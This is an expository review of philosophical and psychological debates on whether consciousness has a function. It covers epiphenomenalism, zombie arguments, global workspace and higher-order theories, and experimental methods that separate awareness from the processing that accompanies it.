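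It also would not follow that people needed to be aware of the processes behind their feelings. Someone who burns a hand feels pain but does not experience how their brain produced it from the skin's signals, and James's argument gives no reason to think that experiencing this would have left them better or worse off. The same is true of processes whose results people seldom notice. Digestion is vital and normally goes unfelt, but we cannot infer from the usefulness of pain whether feeling more of our digestion would have helped.

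## If a task can be done without awareness, is awareness useless?

James argued from the fit between feelings and survival that consciousness does something. Sceptics often infer that it does nothing from tasks that people, animals or machines can do without it. This doesn't follow, because an ability can be useful to one animal even if another does the same task without it. Bats can navigate in the dark by listening to the echoes of their own calls, but hawks have no sonar and need sight to avoid flying into things.

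In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity people do with consciousness could in principle be done without it. They distinguish this from epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. Even if a task could be done without consciousness, consciousness may still contribute to how humans do it. Flanagan and Polger think that an unconscious creature could learn, for example, but they suspect that consciousness helps humans learn.

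Ned Block makes a similar point about the heart in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*. A body could manage without a heart if its blood vessels could squeeze the blood along by themselves, but our hearts still pump our blood. Similarly, some people get rich because they have a business degree, even though it's possible to get rich without one.

Block adds that evolution often takes whichever workable option is most readily available, so consciousness could have evolved for a job that something else could also have done. Flanagan and Polger seem to require that consciousness do the job better than an unconscious alternative. A male luna moth can fly miles to a female by following her scent, and they ask what advantage felt lust could have over a sensor that works without any feeling. Lust may have no advantage, and our ancestors' brains may just have been closer to producing it than to producing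 an equally good substitute.

### Four claims about awareness and a task

People who say that awareness matters for a task may mean several things. Suppose someone crosses their bedroom at night with the lamp on.

- Awareness may be necessary for a task. Sight is not necessary for crossing the bedroom, because people can feel their way along the wall.
- People may normally use awareness for the task, as they normally use sight to cross a lit room.
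- Awareness may improve how well they do it. People who can see cross the room faster and stub fewer toes.
- Awareness may merely accompany the task. The lamp may hum every time, but the hum guides nobody.

If someone can do a task without awareness, the task does not require awareness, but any of the other claims could still be true. People could also normally use awareness for a task without benefiting from it, just as someone who always takes the bus might get there equally fast by train.

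Finding that people never do a task without awareness would not settle whether awareness helps them do it, either. If a lamp could not shine without humming, people would always cross the lit room to the sound of the hum, but the hum would not help them cross it.

### Creatures without experience

Philosophers often discuss conscious inessentialism using zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. Some zombies have different insides from ours, such as electronic ones. Others, including those in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, are physically identical to conscious people.

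If an electronic zombie behaved as we do, its circuits might be doing what experience does in us, so experience could still be useful to us. A physical duplicate of us, however, would have the same physical causes inside it as we do. If it behaved as we do without experience, experience would seem to play no part in causing our behavior. According to *Zapping the zombies*, anyone who can conceive of such a duplicate must also be able to conceive of a non-physical something that makes us conscious but has no physical effects.

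Dennett criticized Flanagan and Polger's paper in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995). In *Zombies Explained* (2000), Polger replied that a theory can allow for unconscious creatures that function as we do without implying epiphenomenalism, and that Dennett had made a common mistake about functions. Polger's reply works well for creatures that differ from us internally, but it is harder to defend for exact physical duplicates. Flanagan and Polger note, however, that unconscious physical duplicates are impossible if mental states are brain states.

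Their paper responded to the philosopher Todd Moody, who had imagined a planet populated entirely by zombies. Moody granted that a zombie growing up among us could learn to talk about dreams and feelings. But he thought zombies left to themselves would never invent such words, because they would have nothing for the words to describe.

Flanagan and Polger describe how zombies might come to talk about "seeing" and "dreams". Zombies who noticed that others sometimes walked into trees could start warning them to turn their light sensors the right way, and call this "seeing". If the speech centres in their brains stayed active during sleep, they could report the resulting stories in the morning and call them "dreams". They could also wonder whether other zombies really had "dreams" or only told such stories on waking.

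The story shows that such words could arise without experience, but Flanagan and Polger concede that this would be extremely unlikely. This matters for evolution because, if creatures without experience would hardly ever start talking about it, the fact that people do is some evidence that experience affects what they say. An epiphenomenalist has to explain this talk by brain processes alone, and also explain why it is so often true.

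### Does awareness always come too late?

*Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* (Velmans, 1991) is the most thorough attempt to show that consciousness plays no part in processing information. Psychologists had suggested that people need consciousness to identify unfamiliar things, learn, remember, choose, plan and create. Velmans argued that the brain either can do each of these things without awareness or has already done it by the time awareness arises.

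In experiments by John Groeger, people heard a sentence such as "She looked ---- in her new coat" in one ear while the word "snug" was played in the other. They completed the sentence with "smug" or "cosy". When "snug" was just loud enough to hear, people tended to choose "smug", which sounds like it. When it was too quiet to hear, they tended to choose "cosy", which is closer in meaning. Velmans concluded that their brains had analysed the meaning of a word they were not aware of.

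Other evidence concerns timing. People can press a button about 100 milliseconds after something touches their skin, but by Libet's estimate they may not feel a very faint touch until about 500 milliseconds after it. If so, they respond before they feel anything, though it seems to them that the feeling came first. Velmans acknowledges that Libet's interpretation is controversial. He also mentions drivers who swerve skilfully out of danger and afterwards say they don't know how they missed the other car.

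For planning, Velmans asks readers to notice what happens when they pause mid-sentence to find the right word. They may feel some effort, but they do not experience the search. Creative people often report that the solution to a problem came to them without warning after they had worked hard on it and put it aside.

Velmans also explains why consciousness still seems necessary for so much. It nearly always accompanies focal attention, the concentrated processing the brain gives to a few things at a time. Whatever removes awareness of something usually disrupts this processing too, so people do worse, and we wrongly blame the missing awareness.

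In an experiment by James Neely, people had to decide whether strings of letters were words. Before each string they saw another word, and when that word was "body", they knew to expect part of a building, such as "door". When the string appeared 250 milliseconds later, this expectation made no difference, and people were about 40 milliseconds faster than usual to recognise "heart", which is related to "body". When it appeared after 750 milliseconds, they were faster to recognise the building words they expected and about 40 milliseconds slower than usual to recognise "heart". Many psychologists attributed the later effect to consciousness. Velmans replied that focal attention could produce it even if the accompanying experience did nothing.

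That reply is good, but it shows only that Neely's experiment doesn't establish a role for experience. Velmans's other evidence doesn't establish his conclusion either. Groeger's results suggest that people can analyse a word's meaning without awareness, but people might still normally use awareness when they follow a conversation. The pause in mid-sentence shows that people are unaware of how they find a word, but it doesn't show that experiencing the word has no effect on what they do next.

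### Two places for consciousness in the brain

Block thinks Velmans's own evidence counts against epiphenomenalism. He compares two simple models, each with specialised systems, such as one for recognising words, and an executive system that controls attention, reasoning, reports and deliberate action.

In the first model, information from the specialised systems has to pass through consciousness, which combines it and sends it to the executive system, so consciousness has a function. In the second model, information goes straight to the executive system, which may then send some of it to consciousness. Consciousness sends nothing back, so it has no effect on what the person does.

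Only the second model allows information from the specialised systems to reach the executive system without becoming conscious. Velmans searched widely for sophisticated processing without consciousness, but in Block's view all the convincing cases took place within the specialised systems. The results therefore favour the first model, in which consciousness does something.

Block considers several possible exceptions. The driver who swerved may have been briefly aware of what they were doing and then forgotten it. An idea that pops into someone's head may come from unconscious work in the executive system, but the first model only requires information to be conscious when it enters that system. In that model, information can also pass from consciousness back to the executive system, which is how people can report that the idea came to them.

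Blindsight is another possible exception. One patient told X's from O's on 27 of 30 trials, though he said he could see nothing. Block points out that such patients could conceivably learn to say they somehow know there is a cup on the left, though they can't see it. That would suggest unconscious information had reached the executive system, but Block knew of no patient who had learned to do this.

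The exception Velmans argues for most strongly comes from people with amnesia. They learned a repeating sequence in a task that required attention, but did not report noticing any pattern. Block suggested that they had noticed it and forgotten. In *Consciousness From a First-Person Perspective* (1991), Velmans replied that healthy young adults had also learned the sequence without being able to report it. Another commentator objected that people in such experiments may know enough fragments of a pattern to improve their performance. Velmans answered that they still learn more than they can report, and that the amnesic patients showed no sign of even fragmentary knowledge.

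Block's evidence would be weak even if there were no exceptions. Velmans thinks focal attention nearly always produces consciousness, so he too would expect few cases in which the executive system used information that was not conscious. He can also explain the limits of blindsight, such as why thirsty patients make no attempt to pick up a glass of water in the part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing. Block can say this is because they are not conscious of the glass, but Velmans can say it is because information about the glass has not spread through the brain. Block himself says it would be foolish to think the evidence gives much support to any theory.

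Velmans also objects to being called an epiphenomenalist. He holds that conscious states have effects from the point of view of the person who has them. An outside observer can fully explain the same behaviour in terms of the brain, and to him the two accounts complement each other. But if both accounts describe the same causes, it is misleading to say that consciousness performs none of its supposed functions. It would be better to say that the observer can describe those functions without mentioning consciousness.

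### The same brain with nothing conscious

White makes a more general argument, which depends on distinguishing information from the fact that it is conscious. When someone sees a red patch, neurons carry the information that it is red. This information is also conscious, as is everything else the person experiences. White thinks that the information and its location in the brain account for all of its effects.

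The psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that being conscious of an event helps people store a memory of it. White replies that people store the memory because the information is located where it can enter memory. Even to report "I consciously saw red", a person only needs information about the experience to reach the system that produces speech. White concludes that a system exactly like the human brain, but without consciousness, would work in exactly the same way.

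White adds that conscious experience may still have a function, but that we should not credit it with what information does. It is hard to see what function could be left, though, because if experience made any difference to how a brain worked, the two brains would work differently.

White is right that we can describe most models of the brain without using the word "conscious", but leaving out a word does not remove the thing it refers to. A plumber could explain a burst pipe in terms of H2O molecules without mentioning water, but a pipe could not be full of H2O and contain no water. If experience is a brain process, a brain exactly like ours but without consciousness may be equally impossible. White also says that nobody has explained how brains generate conscious experience. Until somebody does, we cannot tell whether a brain otherwise identical to ours could lack it.

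Physicalists answer epiphenomenalism, the view that mental events have no physical effects, by arguing that mental events are physical events. If they are, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may have physical effects. Pain would then be part of the brain activity that pulls a hand out of a fire, and would not have to compete with that activity as a cause.

Even if a conscious state has effects, it might have them only because of properties other than being felt, just as feathers help a bird fly whatever their colour. Akagi (2019), in *Phenomenality, conscious states, and consciousness inessentialism*, warns that "phenomenal consciousness" can mean either conscious states or the property of being felt, and that researchers confuse the two. Physicalists can reply that the feeling is itself the property that causes the effects, but they need evidence for this as well as for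 the claim that pain is a brain process.

Fitch and colleagues argue that if felt experience has a function that nothing else duplicates, a creature without experience would lack that function and could not behave exactly as we do. Such a creature, a zombie, might snatch its hand from a hot stove and shout "Ouch!", so it would seem normal at first. But if people need to feel pain in order to learn to avoid the stove, the zombie will keep going back and burning itself.

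They admit that they may seem to be assuming what zombie enthusiasts deny, since the thought experiment is meant to show that a creature could behave as we do without experience. They think it is too early to give up looking for a function for experience. To rule out every kind of zombie, their argument also needs that function to be one that nothing else could perform. If feeling pain is only how humans happen to learn about stoves, a robot could learn in another way and still behave as we do. Pain's role in human learning would still rule out a creature that had all our other causes of behaviour, lacked only the feeling, and learned just as well.

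### A purpose without effects

The psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley combine epiphenomenalism with an evolutionary purpose. According to Closer to Truth's *Halligan and Oakley’s Species-Enhancing Epiphenomenalism*, they think inner feelings have no causal powers but evolved from the workings of the brain.

Interalia Magazine's *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness* proposes that unconscious brain systems carry out all psychological processing and feed selected results into a "personal narrative", a running record of what a person perceives, thinks, feels and intends. People can share parts of this narrative through speech, art and other means, which helps groups cooperate and builds up a culture. In this model, awareness passively accompanies the narrative and has no influence on thought or behaviour, yet it evolved to help people pass on their ideas and feelings.

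Taken literally, these claims are inconsistent, because natural selection cannot favour a trait that has no effects. In the model, the brain shares the contents of the narrative, and awareness does not help it do so. Halligan and Oakley point out that selection can act on groups as well as individuals, but awareness would still have to change what people did before it could help their group outcompete one whose members lacked it.

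One of two ways to make the view consistent is to say that the narrative evolved for its social uses and that awareness is a by-product of it. This is a coherent form of epiphenomenalism, but it leaves awareness with no social purpose.

The other relies on Halligan and Oakley's statement that awareness lacks any "independent" causal influence. They compare awareness to eating, which does not exist separately from the physical workings of the gut. But eating still has effects, since it keeps people alive. If awareness is related to the brain in the same way, it could help people communicate, and they would have no reason to call it an epiphenomenon.

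## What is consciousness thought to be for?

Consciousness may contribute to what people do even where something else could have done the same job. Fitch and colleagues find wide agreement that it makes thinking and behaviour more flexible, but theorists disagree about how. Five proposals are more specific. Consciousness doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, so several could be true at once.

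### Sharing information across the brain

Someone who hears a kettle whistle can walk to the kitchen, mention it to a friend, remember it later or decide to ignore it. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory explains how one sound can serve so many purposes. The brain has many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or steering a hand, which work at the same time and mostly lack access to each other's information. They compete to put information into a workspace that has room for very little. The information that gets in becomes conscious because it is available to all the other processes for a moment.

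The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons. When a signal is strong enough, a network with long-range connections suddenly amplifies it and spreads it across the brain. They call this ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an important part of this network. A weaker signal stays local and fades, though it may still affect behaviour.

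The theory is mainly about access consciousness. It implies that information should be conscious when several systems need it, or when a person has to combine it with other information in a new way. We should therefore be conscious of the whistle, but not of the early steps by which the brain analyses its pitch, because only the hearing system uses them.

It would be natural to assume that the most useful information wins the competition. Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access*, show that it need not. They give the example of a student who is trying to solve a maths problem while worrying about an emotionally charged conversation. In their model, each process *i* has a score, which is the value of its information for the task (*v*ᵢ) plus the effort that goes into amplifying it (*e*ᵢ). Its chance of winning the workspace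 is

exp(β(*v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β(*v*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ))

where β measures how strongly the competition favours higher scores. When β is zero, every process has the same chance. As β grows, the highest score comes to win nearly every time. Effort has a cost, and the model assumes that each process makes whatever effort pays best, given the efforts of the others.

Suppose that the cost is (γᵢ/2)*e*ᵢ² and that winning is worth *v*ᵢ. The less valuable of two processes, number 2, then wins more than half the time once β exceeds

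4(*v*₁ − *v*₂) / (*v*₂/γ₂ − *v*₁/γ₁)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive, which means that process 2 is cheap enough to amplify. If the maths has a value of 1.2 and the worry a value of 1, but the maths costs twice as much to amplify (γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 1), the threshold is 2. When β is 1, the maths wins 52.5 percent of the time. When β is 3, the worry wins 57 percent of the time. Sharper competition therefore favours the information that is easier to amplify.

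Drousiotis and colleagues also prove that no stable rule can always choose the process with the highest score. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny disturbance changes which is higher, so each process's chance of being chosen would jump between zero and one. A brain that avoids such jumps will sometimes choose the process with the lower score.

The model could explain why a worry or a tune fills someone's mind when they have more useful things to think about. But nobody has measured these values and costs in a brain, so we don't know whether this is what happens. The model also covers only a single contest with one winner, whereas real competition goes on all day and learning may change the costs.

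Dehaene's version has faced a more direct test. Supporters of the theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on predictions in advance with neutral researchers, who then collected the data. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

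If the workspace updates whenever experience changes, the prefrontal cortex should respond briefly when a picture appears and again when it disappears. Researchers analysed data from 655 prefrontal electrodes in patients with epilepsy. A response to a picture appearing was found at 123 of them, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or object it was. They also found almost no sign of which way a face was turned, although the participants could see this clearly. A central prediction of the rival theory also failed, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as people saw the picture.

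These results count against the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything people experience. They are weaker evidence against the claim about what consciousness is for. Participants never had to use the direction a face was pointing, so the experiment did not test whether that information was available for other tasks. The prefrontal cortex might broadcast only a summary, or the workspace might lie partly outside it. But if supporters can relocate the workspace after each disappointing result, the theory will become hard to test. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that supporters have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in non-human primates and mice.

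The main objection is that broadcasting may not explain experience, even if the brain works as the theory describes. The benefits come from spreading information, and White would say that information could spread just as well without being conscious. Ned Block suggests that experience may cause the brain to broadcast information, rather than result from broadcasting. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) quotes this suggestion and cites evidence that what people experience affects how they attend to a picture, rather than the reverse. If Block is right, experience has a function, but the workspace theory describes the effects of experience rather than what it is.

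### Checking the brain's own signals

In *The evolution of consciousness*, Carruthers uses the example of a desert traveller to show what a creature gains by being able to think about its own experiences. The traveller sees an oasis, but mirages have fooled her before, so she wonders whether it is really there or only seems to be.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain represents that state as well as the thing the state is about. For the traveller to see the oasis, her brain has to represent water. For her to see it consciously, her brain also has to represent, roughly, that she is seeing water. Metacognitive versions of these theories explain why this could be useful. Visual neurons are active when people see something, when they imagine it, and sometimes for no reason. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau suggests that another part of the brain judges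 which of this activity reflects the world, and that people consciously see whatever it judges to be real.

These theories are about phenomenal consciousness. If they are right, we should be aware of perceptions, memories and mental images, because mistaking one for another can be harmful. We should be unaware of the process that checks for such mistakes, unless the brain represents that process too. We should also be unaware of the early stages of vision.

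Someone looking at a Van Gogh painting experiences far more colours and textures than they could describe. Carruthers argues that if each one needed its own higher-order thought (a thought about the experience), the brain would have to produce a vast number of thoughts at every moment, with no obvious benefit. People have no need to think about an experience until they have some reason to doubt it. Other theorists propose an inner sense that scans experiences much as the eyes scan the world. Carruthers replies that this sense would have to be almost as complex as the visual system, and he finds no plausible reason for it to have evolved.

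Carruthers proposed instead that an experience need only be available to higher-order thought to be conscious. On this account, which Carruthers later gave up, our ancestors evolved an ability to read other people's minds. This ability needed access to what they themselves heard and saw in order to interpret speech and gestures. Consciousness arose as a by-product of that access, and only later helped people recognise illusions. So even if a higher-order theory is right, consciousness may not have evolved to check signals.

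The most common complaint about higher-order theories is that their requirements for consciousness are too strict. If consciousness requires the ability to think about one's experiences, a creature with no concept of experience would feel nothing when it was hurt. Versions that require only an automatic check avoid this problem, but it isn't clear why such a check should feel like anything.

The brain may also be able to judge how reliable its signals are without awareness. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, people's confidence reflected even the cursor deviations they had failed to detect. If they were not even faintly aware of those deviations, their brains were adjusting how far to trust a signal that had never become conscious.

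### Settling conflicts between actions

People breathe all night without noticing, but a swimmer who holds her breath under water is soon aware of little except the urge to breathe. Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella (2012) use this example in *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* to explain an earlier theory by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella.

Many researchers think that consciousness brings together information that would otherwise stay separate. Poehlman and colleagues consider this too broad, because the brain combines much information unconsciously. For example, it combines sight and hearing to locate a sound. It can also link what a person senses to an action, as when someone swallows by reflex or presses the correct button in response to a signal shown too briefly to see. In Morsella's theory, consciousness is necessary only when two plans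 compete for control of the skeletal muscles, the muscles people can move at will.

*The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* (2014) calls the outcome an integrated action when two plans, each strong enough to drive behaviour alone, are active at once and are directed at the same muscles. Examples include resisting the urge to scratch an itch and keeping hold of a dish that is too hot.

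The swimmer feels an urge to inhale and also wants not to. Because she is conscious of both, both can influence what she does, and she holds her breath but moves less comfortably. Without consciousness, only one of the two would control her behaviour, and she might inhale water. She is not aware of how her brain resolves the conflict. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021) summarises a later version of the theory, in which everything a person is conscious of at one moment forms a single field. The brain keeps updating this field and uses it to select the most suitable action.

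The theory concerns experience in its most basic form and makes unusually definite predictions. Conflicts over what smooth muscle does, as in the pupil and the gut, should never become conscious, because people cannot move that muscle at will. Breathing uses skeletal muscle, so it should become conscious when something else competes with it. Poehlman and colleagues also point to anarchic hand syndrome, in which a person's hand does things they don't intend, such as tugging at their shirt. They suggest that such actions look inappropriate because they are cut off from consciousness, and so from information that should influence them.

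But the brain also settles some conflicts over skeletal muscles without awareness. People have to stop breathing briefly whenever they swallow, and the brainstem usually arranges this without their noticing. Morsella could reply that a single reflex system coordinates breathing and swallowing, whereas the swimmer's wish to stay under water comes from elsewhere in the brain. That distinction is reasonable, but the theory then needs a way to predict which conflicts should involve awareness without first checking whether people are aware of them. It's also possible that conflict produces awareness that does nothing to resolve it.

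### Living with others

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo argued in 2010 that conscious thought helps people take part in social and cultural life. Their claim is about one part of conscious experience, the kind of thinking in which people put ideas in order, as in a sentence or an argument, and imagine events that are not happening now. Someone who is late for dinner can work out an apology, imagine how the host will take it and improve it. People can easily share such thoughts and use other people's knowledge in their own thinking.

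On this view, people should be conscious of things they may have to explain, discuss or plan together, but have no need to be conscious of how they control their hand movements. The view may explain why so much conscious thought takes the form of words, but it doesn't explain why a toothache hurts. It also leaves open whether the benefit comes from the experience of thinking or only from the brain processes that put the words in order.

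Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, also give consciousness a social origin, but a much older one. They are interested in sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and propose that it first became useful by keeping groups of animals together:

1. Animals lived in groups before the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared about 530 million years ago. They moved slowly, if at all, and reacted directly to their surroundings, so they could stay together without following what the others did.
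2. Animals then evolved muscles, better senses and nervous systems that could learn. Two animals in the same place might now do different things, and groups were in danger of breaking up.
3. Animals that felt bad when alone and good in company paid more attention to each other. They learned to predict what the others would do, and so kept the protection of the group.

If this is right, feelings about company and isolation should be among the oldest and strongest, and self-awareness should have come later. Simple, direct reactions to the surroundings would not have needed consciousness.

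Andrews and Miller extend William James's argument that harmful things feel bad because feelings affect behaviour. They think James overlooked social pain, which many animals seem to find worse than bodily pain. In experiments they cite, trout put up with increasingly strong electric shocks to get close to another fish, rats preferred company to chocolate, and infant monkeys preferred a soft artificial mother to a wire one that gave milk.

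These experiments show that company matters a great deal to some animals, but they don't show that it was the first thing animals had feelings about. Goldfish in the same kind of experiment did not accept shocks to have company. Feelings about food or injury could be just as old. Andrews and Miller also accept that consciousness has many functions today.

A more serious objection is that groups only need their members to approach and follow each other, and a brain might make them do this without any feeling. Even bacteria form cooperative groups. Andrews and Miller would answer that simple attraction stopped working once animals became unpredictable, but attention and learning could have solved that problem. Andrews and Miller also do not try to explain how feelings first arose.

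They propose testing whether many species learn faster from social signals than from other signals, and whether these species tend to mistake moving objects for living things. Positive results would fit the theory but would not be strong evidence for it, because any animal that depends on a group could benefit from both tendencies, whatever purpose feelings first served.

### Making things matter

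Fitch and colleagues suggested that people may need pain to learn to avoid a hot stove, and Moncoucy and colleagues take the same view. The reflex that pulls a hand away often comes before any pain, but the pain helps people recognise other things that might burn them and makes them take care of the injury.

Animals cannot observe how an action will affect their number of descendants, so they need an approximate guide. In this theory, feelings provide one. Thirst, for example, reflects a shortage of water and motivates the animal to drink. The guide can be inaccurate. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up in the blood, so people can pass out from lack of oxygen without feeling short of breath.

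The theory is about phenomenal consciousness, especially experiences with valence, which feel good or bad. It implies that an animal should feel a condition when it has to learn or decide what to do about it, but that a fixed reflex can run without feeling. Other theorists have related ideas. Nicholas Humphrey thinks that experience makes things matter to the individual. Others think that valence lets animals compare different needs on one scale, and Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with an open-ended kind of learning.

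Moncoucy and colleagues add a second stage, in which feelings become goals. Our ancestors benefited from liking sugar because food was scarce and sugar gave them energy. People now eat it for the pleasure even when it harms them, and some jump off cliffs with a parachute for the thrill. They compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Consciousness would then be an adaptation that no longer fully serves its original function.

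They admit that an unconscious signal could in principle have guided behaviour as well as a feeling does. But they think the second stage shows that experience is more than a by-product. Someone who eats a cake wants the taste, not activity in their opioid receptors, so we can't fully explain why they eat it without mentioning the experience.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the fact that someone may want a taste without thinking about their brain does not show that the taste has effects of its own. A brain without experience could also pursue its internal reward signals for their own sake, which might lead to just as much eating.

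### One word for several things

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, gives another reason to be careful about what feelings do. A rat in danger freezes and its heart speeds up. LeDoux argues that one set of brain circuits produces such reactions unconsciously, while other circuits produce the fear that people in danger often feel at the same time. On this account, the feeling of fear does not cause the reactions, but it could still affect more deliberate behaviour, such as planning a safer way home.

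LeDoux's broader point is that we can't say what consciousness is for until we say which kind we mean. LeDoux uses three kinds that the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished, and suggests a different benefit for each:

- Anoetic consciousness consists of feelings without explicit content, such as a gut feeling or the sense that one's body is one's own. It may have made early mammals more flexible when they looked for food, avoided danger or chose mates.
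- Noetic consciousness is explicit awareness of facts and of things in the world. It may have helped primates use what they knew to predict the results of their actions.
- Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as someone with a past and possible futures. It may have helped humans anticipate what could happen to them.

LeDoux calls these suggestions highly speculative. They are based on which brain areas mammals, primates and humans have, but sharing a brain area with humans does not prove that an animal has the experience associated with that area in humans.

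Still, the distinction makes the five proposals seem less like rivals. Moncoucy and colleagues describe feelings that many animals may have, while Baumeister and Masicampo describe a way of thinking that may be unique to humans. A rat, for example, could feel pain without thinking in this way. Fitch and colleagues also expect many of the proposed functions to be right, each for a different aspect of consciousness. But each theory still has to show that the consciousness it describes performs the proposed function, rather than the processing that comes with it.

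### Flexible use and importance

On most of these views, the brain makes something conscious when it needs to use it flexibly, not simply because it is important. The heart has to keep beating, but people don't have to weigh that against their other plans or discuss it with anyone. Vital processes that run well on a fixed routine should therefore be unconscious. Breathing is the clearest example, because people need to breathe whether they are asleep or swimming, but they only have to hold their breath when swimming.

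The felt-value theory says that hunger and pain are conscious because they reflect what is good or bad for survival. But even on this theory, being important for survival is not enough to make something conscious. High blood pressure can kill people, yet most who have it feel nothing. Our ancestors could have done little about it, so feeling it would hardly have helped them.

The arguments that awareness of a process adds little to survival lead to much the same prediction as the workspace theory. For example, the brain sends commands to the leg muscles during a walk. According to the argument that results are enough, we are unaware of these commands because knowing them would not change what we do. According to the workspace theory, we are unaware of them because no other system needs them. These explanations are nearly the same, since making information more widely available changes nothing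 if no other system can use it. The two approaches agree whenever a process passes its result along a fixed route to a single system.

The "adds little" arguments are about awareness of processes, and do not explain why people experience results such as the sight of the path. The theories of function are mainly about results, and they also predict that awareness will change with circumstances. For example, someone who steps onto ice has to choose where to put each foot, so they should become aware of steps they had been taking automatically. The limited-capacity argument also predicts this, but the argument that results are enough does not. None of these arguments or theories predicts that the walker will become aware of the muscle commands, because the commands still have no use beyond moving the muscles.

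The reasons behind choices are a harder case. People could use knowledge of their reasons to correct mistakes and explain themselves to others, so most theories of function lead us to expect that they have it. People choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues did know much about their reasons, but the stocking shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did not. Evidence that people are mainly unaware of embarrassing reasons would support the idea that ignorance can be useful, but there is little embarrassing about choosing stockings because they were on the right.

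The two approaches also need different evidence about the past. To explain unawareness by natural selection, we have to suppose that some of our ancestors could have been aware of a process and that this awareness, on balance, reduced their fitness. If being conscious is the same thing as being broadcast, however, a process that the brain never broadcasts is unconscious for that reason alone, so no mutation for awareness of it had to appear and die out. We would still have to explain why the brain broadcasts so few processes, and the answer may be that broadcasting more would have added little.

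Familiar examples like the heartbeat only weakly support the prediction that people are aware of the information they can use flexibly. Researchers could test this better by counting how many different tasks a piece of information can guide, then separately checking whether people are aware of it. D.F., who could use a block's width to guide an immediate grasp but little else, fits the prediction. But she had also lost some of the processing of shape, so we cannot tell from her case whether experience makes this information so widely usable in other people.

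## How can an experiment separate awareness from what comes with it?

Experiments on healthy people have a milder form of the problem in D.F.'s case, because awareness and processing tend to change together. Most of these experiments study awareness of the results of processing, such as a shape on a screen, because researchers can easily make a shape harder to see. It is much harder to make people aware of how their brains recognise the shape.

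### Comparing seen and unseen

In the usual design, researchers show people something that they see only some of the time, ask after each trial whether they saw it, and compare the "seen" trials with the "unseen" ones. They may flash a picture and follow it with a mask, lower the picture's contrast, or show each eye a different picture so that one suppresses the other. If people do better on the "seen" trials, or their brains respond differently, the difference may not be due to awareness.

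When one person is aware of something and another isn't, their brains can also differ in how well they processed it. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco give an example in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*. Two friends are in a car at night. The passenger sees a large branch in the lane and shouts, and the driver, who had not noticed it, swerves just in time. Besides being aware of the branch, the passenger could probably say where it was and that it wasn't a snake. The passenger's visual system had processed the branch better than the driver's, so a comparison of their brains would pick up that difference as well as the difference in awareness.

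Viewers can differ from trial to trial even when the picture is identical. Brain rhythms just before a picture appears partly predict whether someone will see it. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* points out that viewers who see the picture then keep it in mind so that they can report it, which viewers who don't see it cannot do. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* adds differences in attention and alertness.

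Researchers can correct for some of the things that come with awareness. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, people looked for masked faces and houses, and the contrast of the mask varied along with whether they reported seeing the picture. When either mask contrast or reported visibility could explain a change in brain activity, the researchers attributed it to the mask. Activity in the higher visual areas still clearly differed with reported visibility. This method corrects for the effects of the mask, but not for a moment of extra attention unrelated to the mask.

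### The bar for "seen"

People also differ in what they are willing to call seeing. Signal detection theory models this by assuming that, on each trial, the visual system produces a signal whose strength varies at random. When the screen is blank, the signal averages zero, with a standard deviation of one. A faint shape raises the average by an amount called d′ ("d prime"), which measures how sensitive the person is. The person says "seen" whenever the signal is above a level they have set, called the criterion.

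Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1.5, but one sets the bar at 0.5 and the other at 2:

| Bar for "seen" | Says "seen" when a shape is there | Says "seen" when the screen is blank | Average signal from shapes called "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | about 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 2% | about 1 |

The two people are equally good at telling shapes from blank screens, yet one reports seeing the shape nearly three times as often. That person also reports seeing a shape on 31 percent of the blank trials, which reveals the difference between them. The last column matters most for research on unconscious processing, because it shows that the cautious person's "unseen" shapes still produce about two thirds of the usual signal. If those shapes influence what the person does next, a researcher may conclude that the influence was unconscious, when the person had a faint impression and chose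 not to call it seeing.

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) deliberately shifted people's bar for reporting that they saw something. Participants watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button whenever they saw a square. They lost a little money for missing a square in half of the blocks, and for reporting one that wasn't there in the other half. The bar, measured from halfway between the average signals with and without a square, rose from −0.30 when misses were penalized to 0.73 when false reports were, while d′ changed little (2.12 and 2.39).

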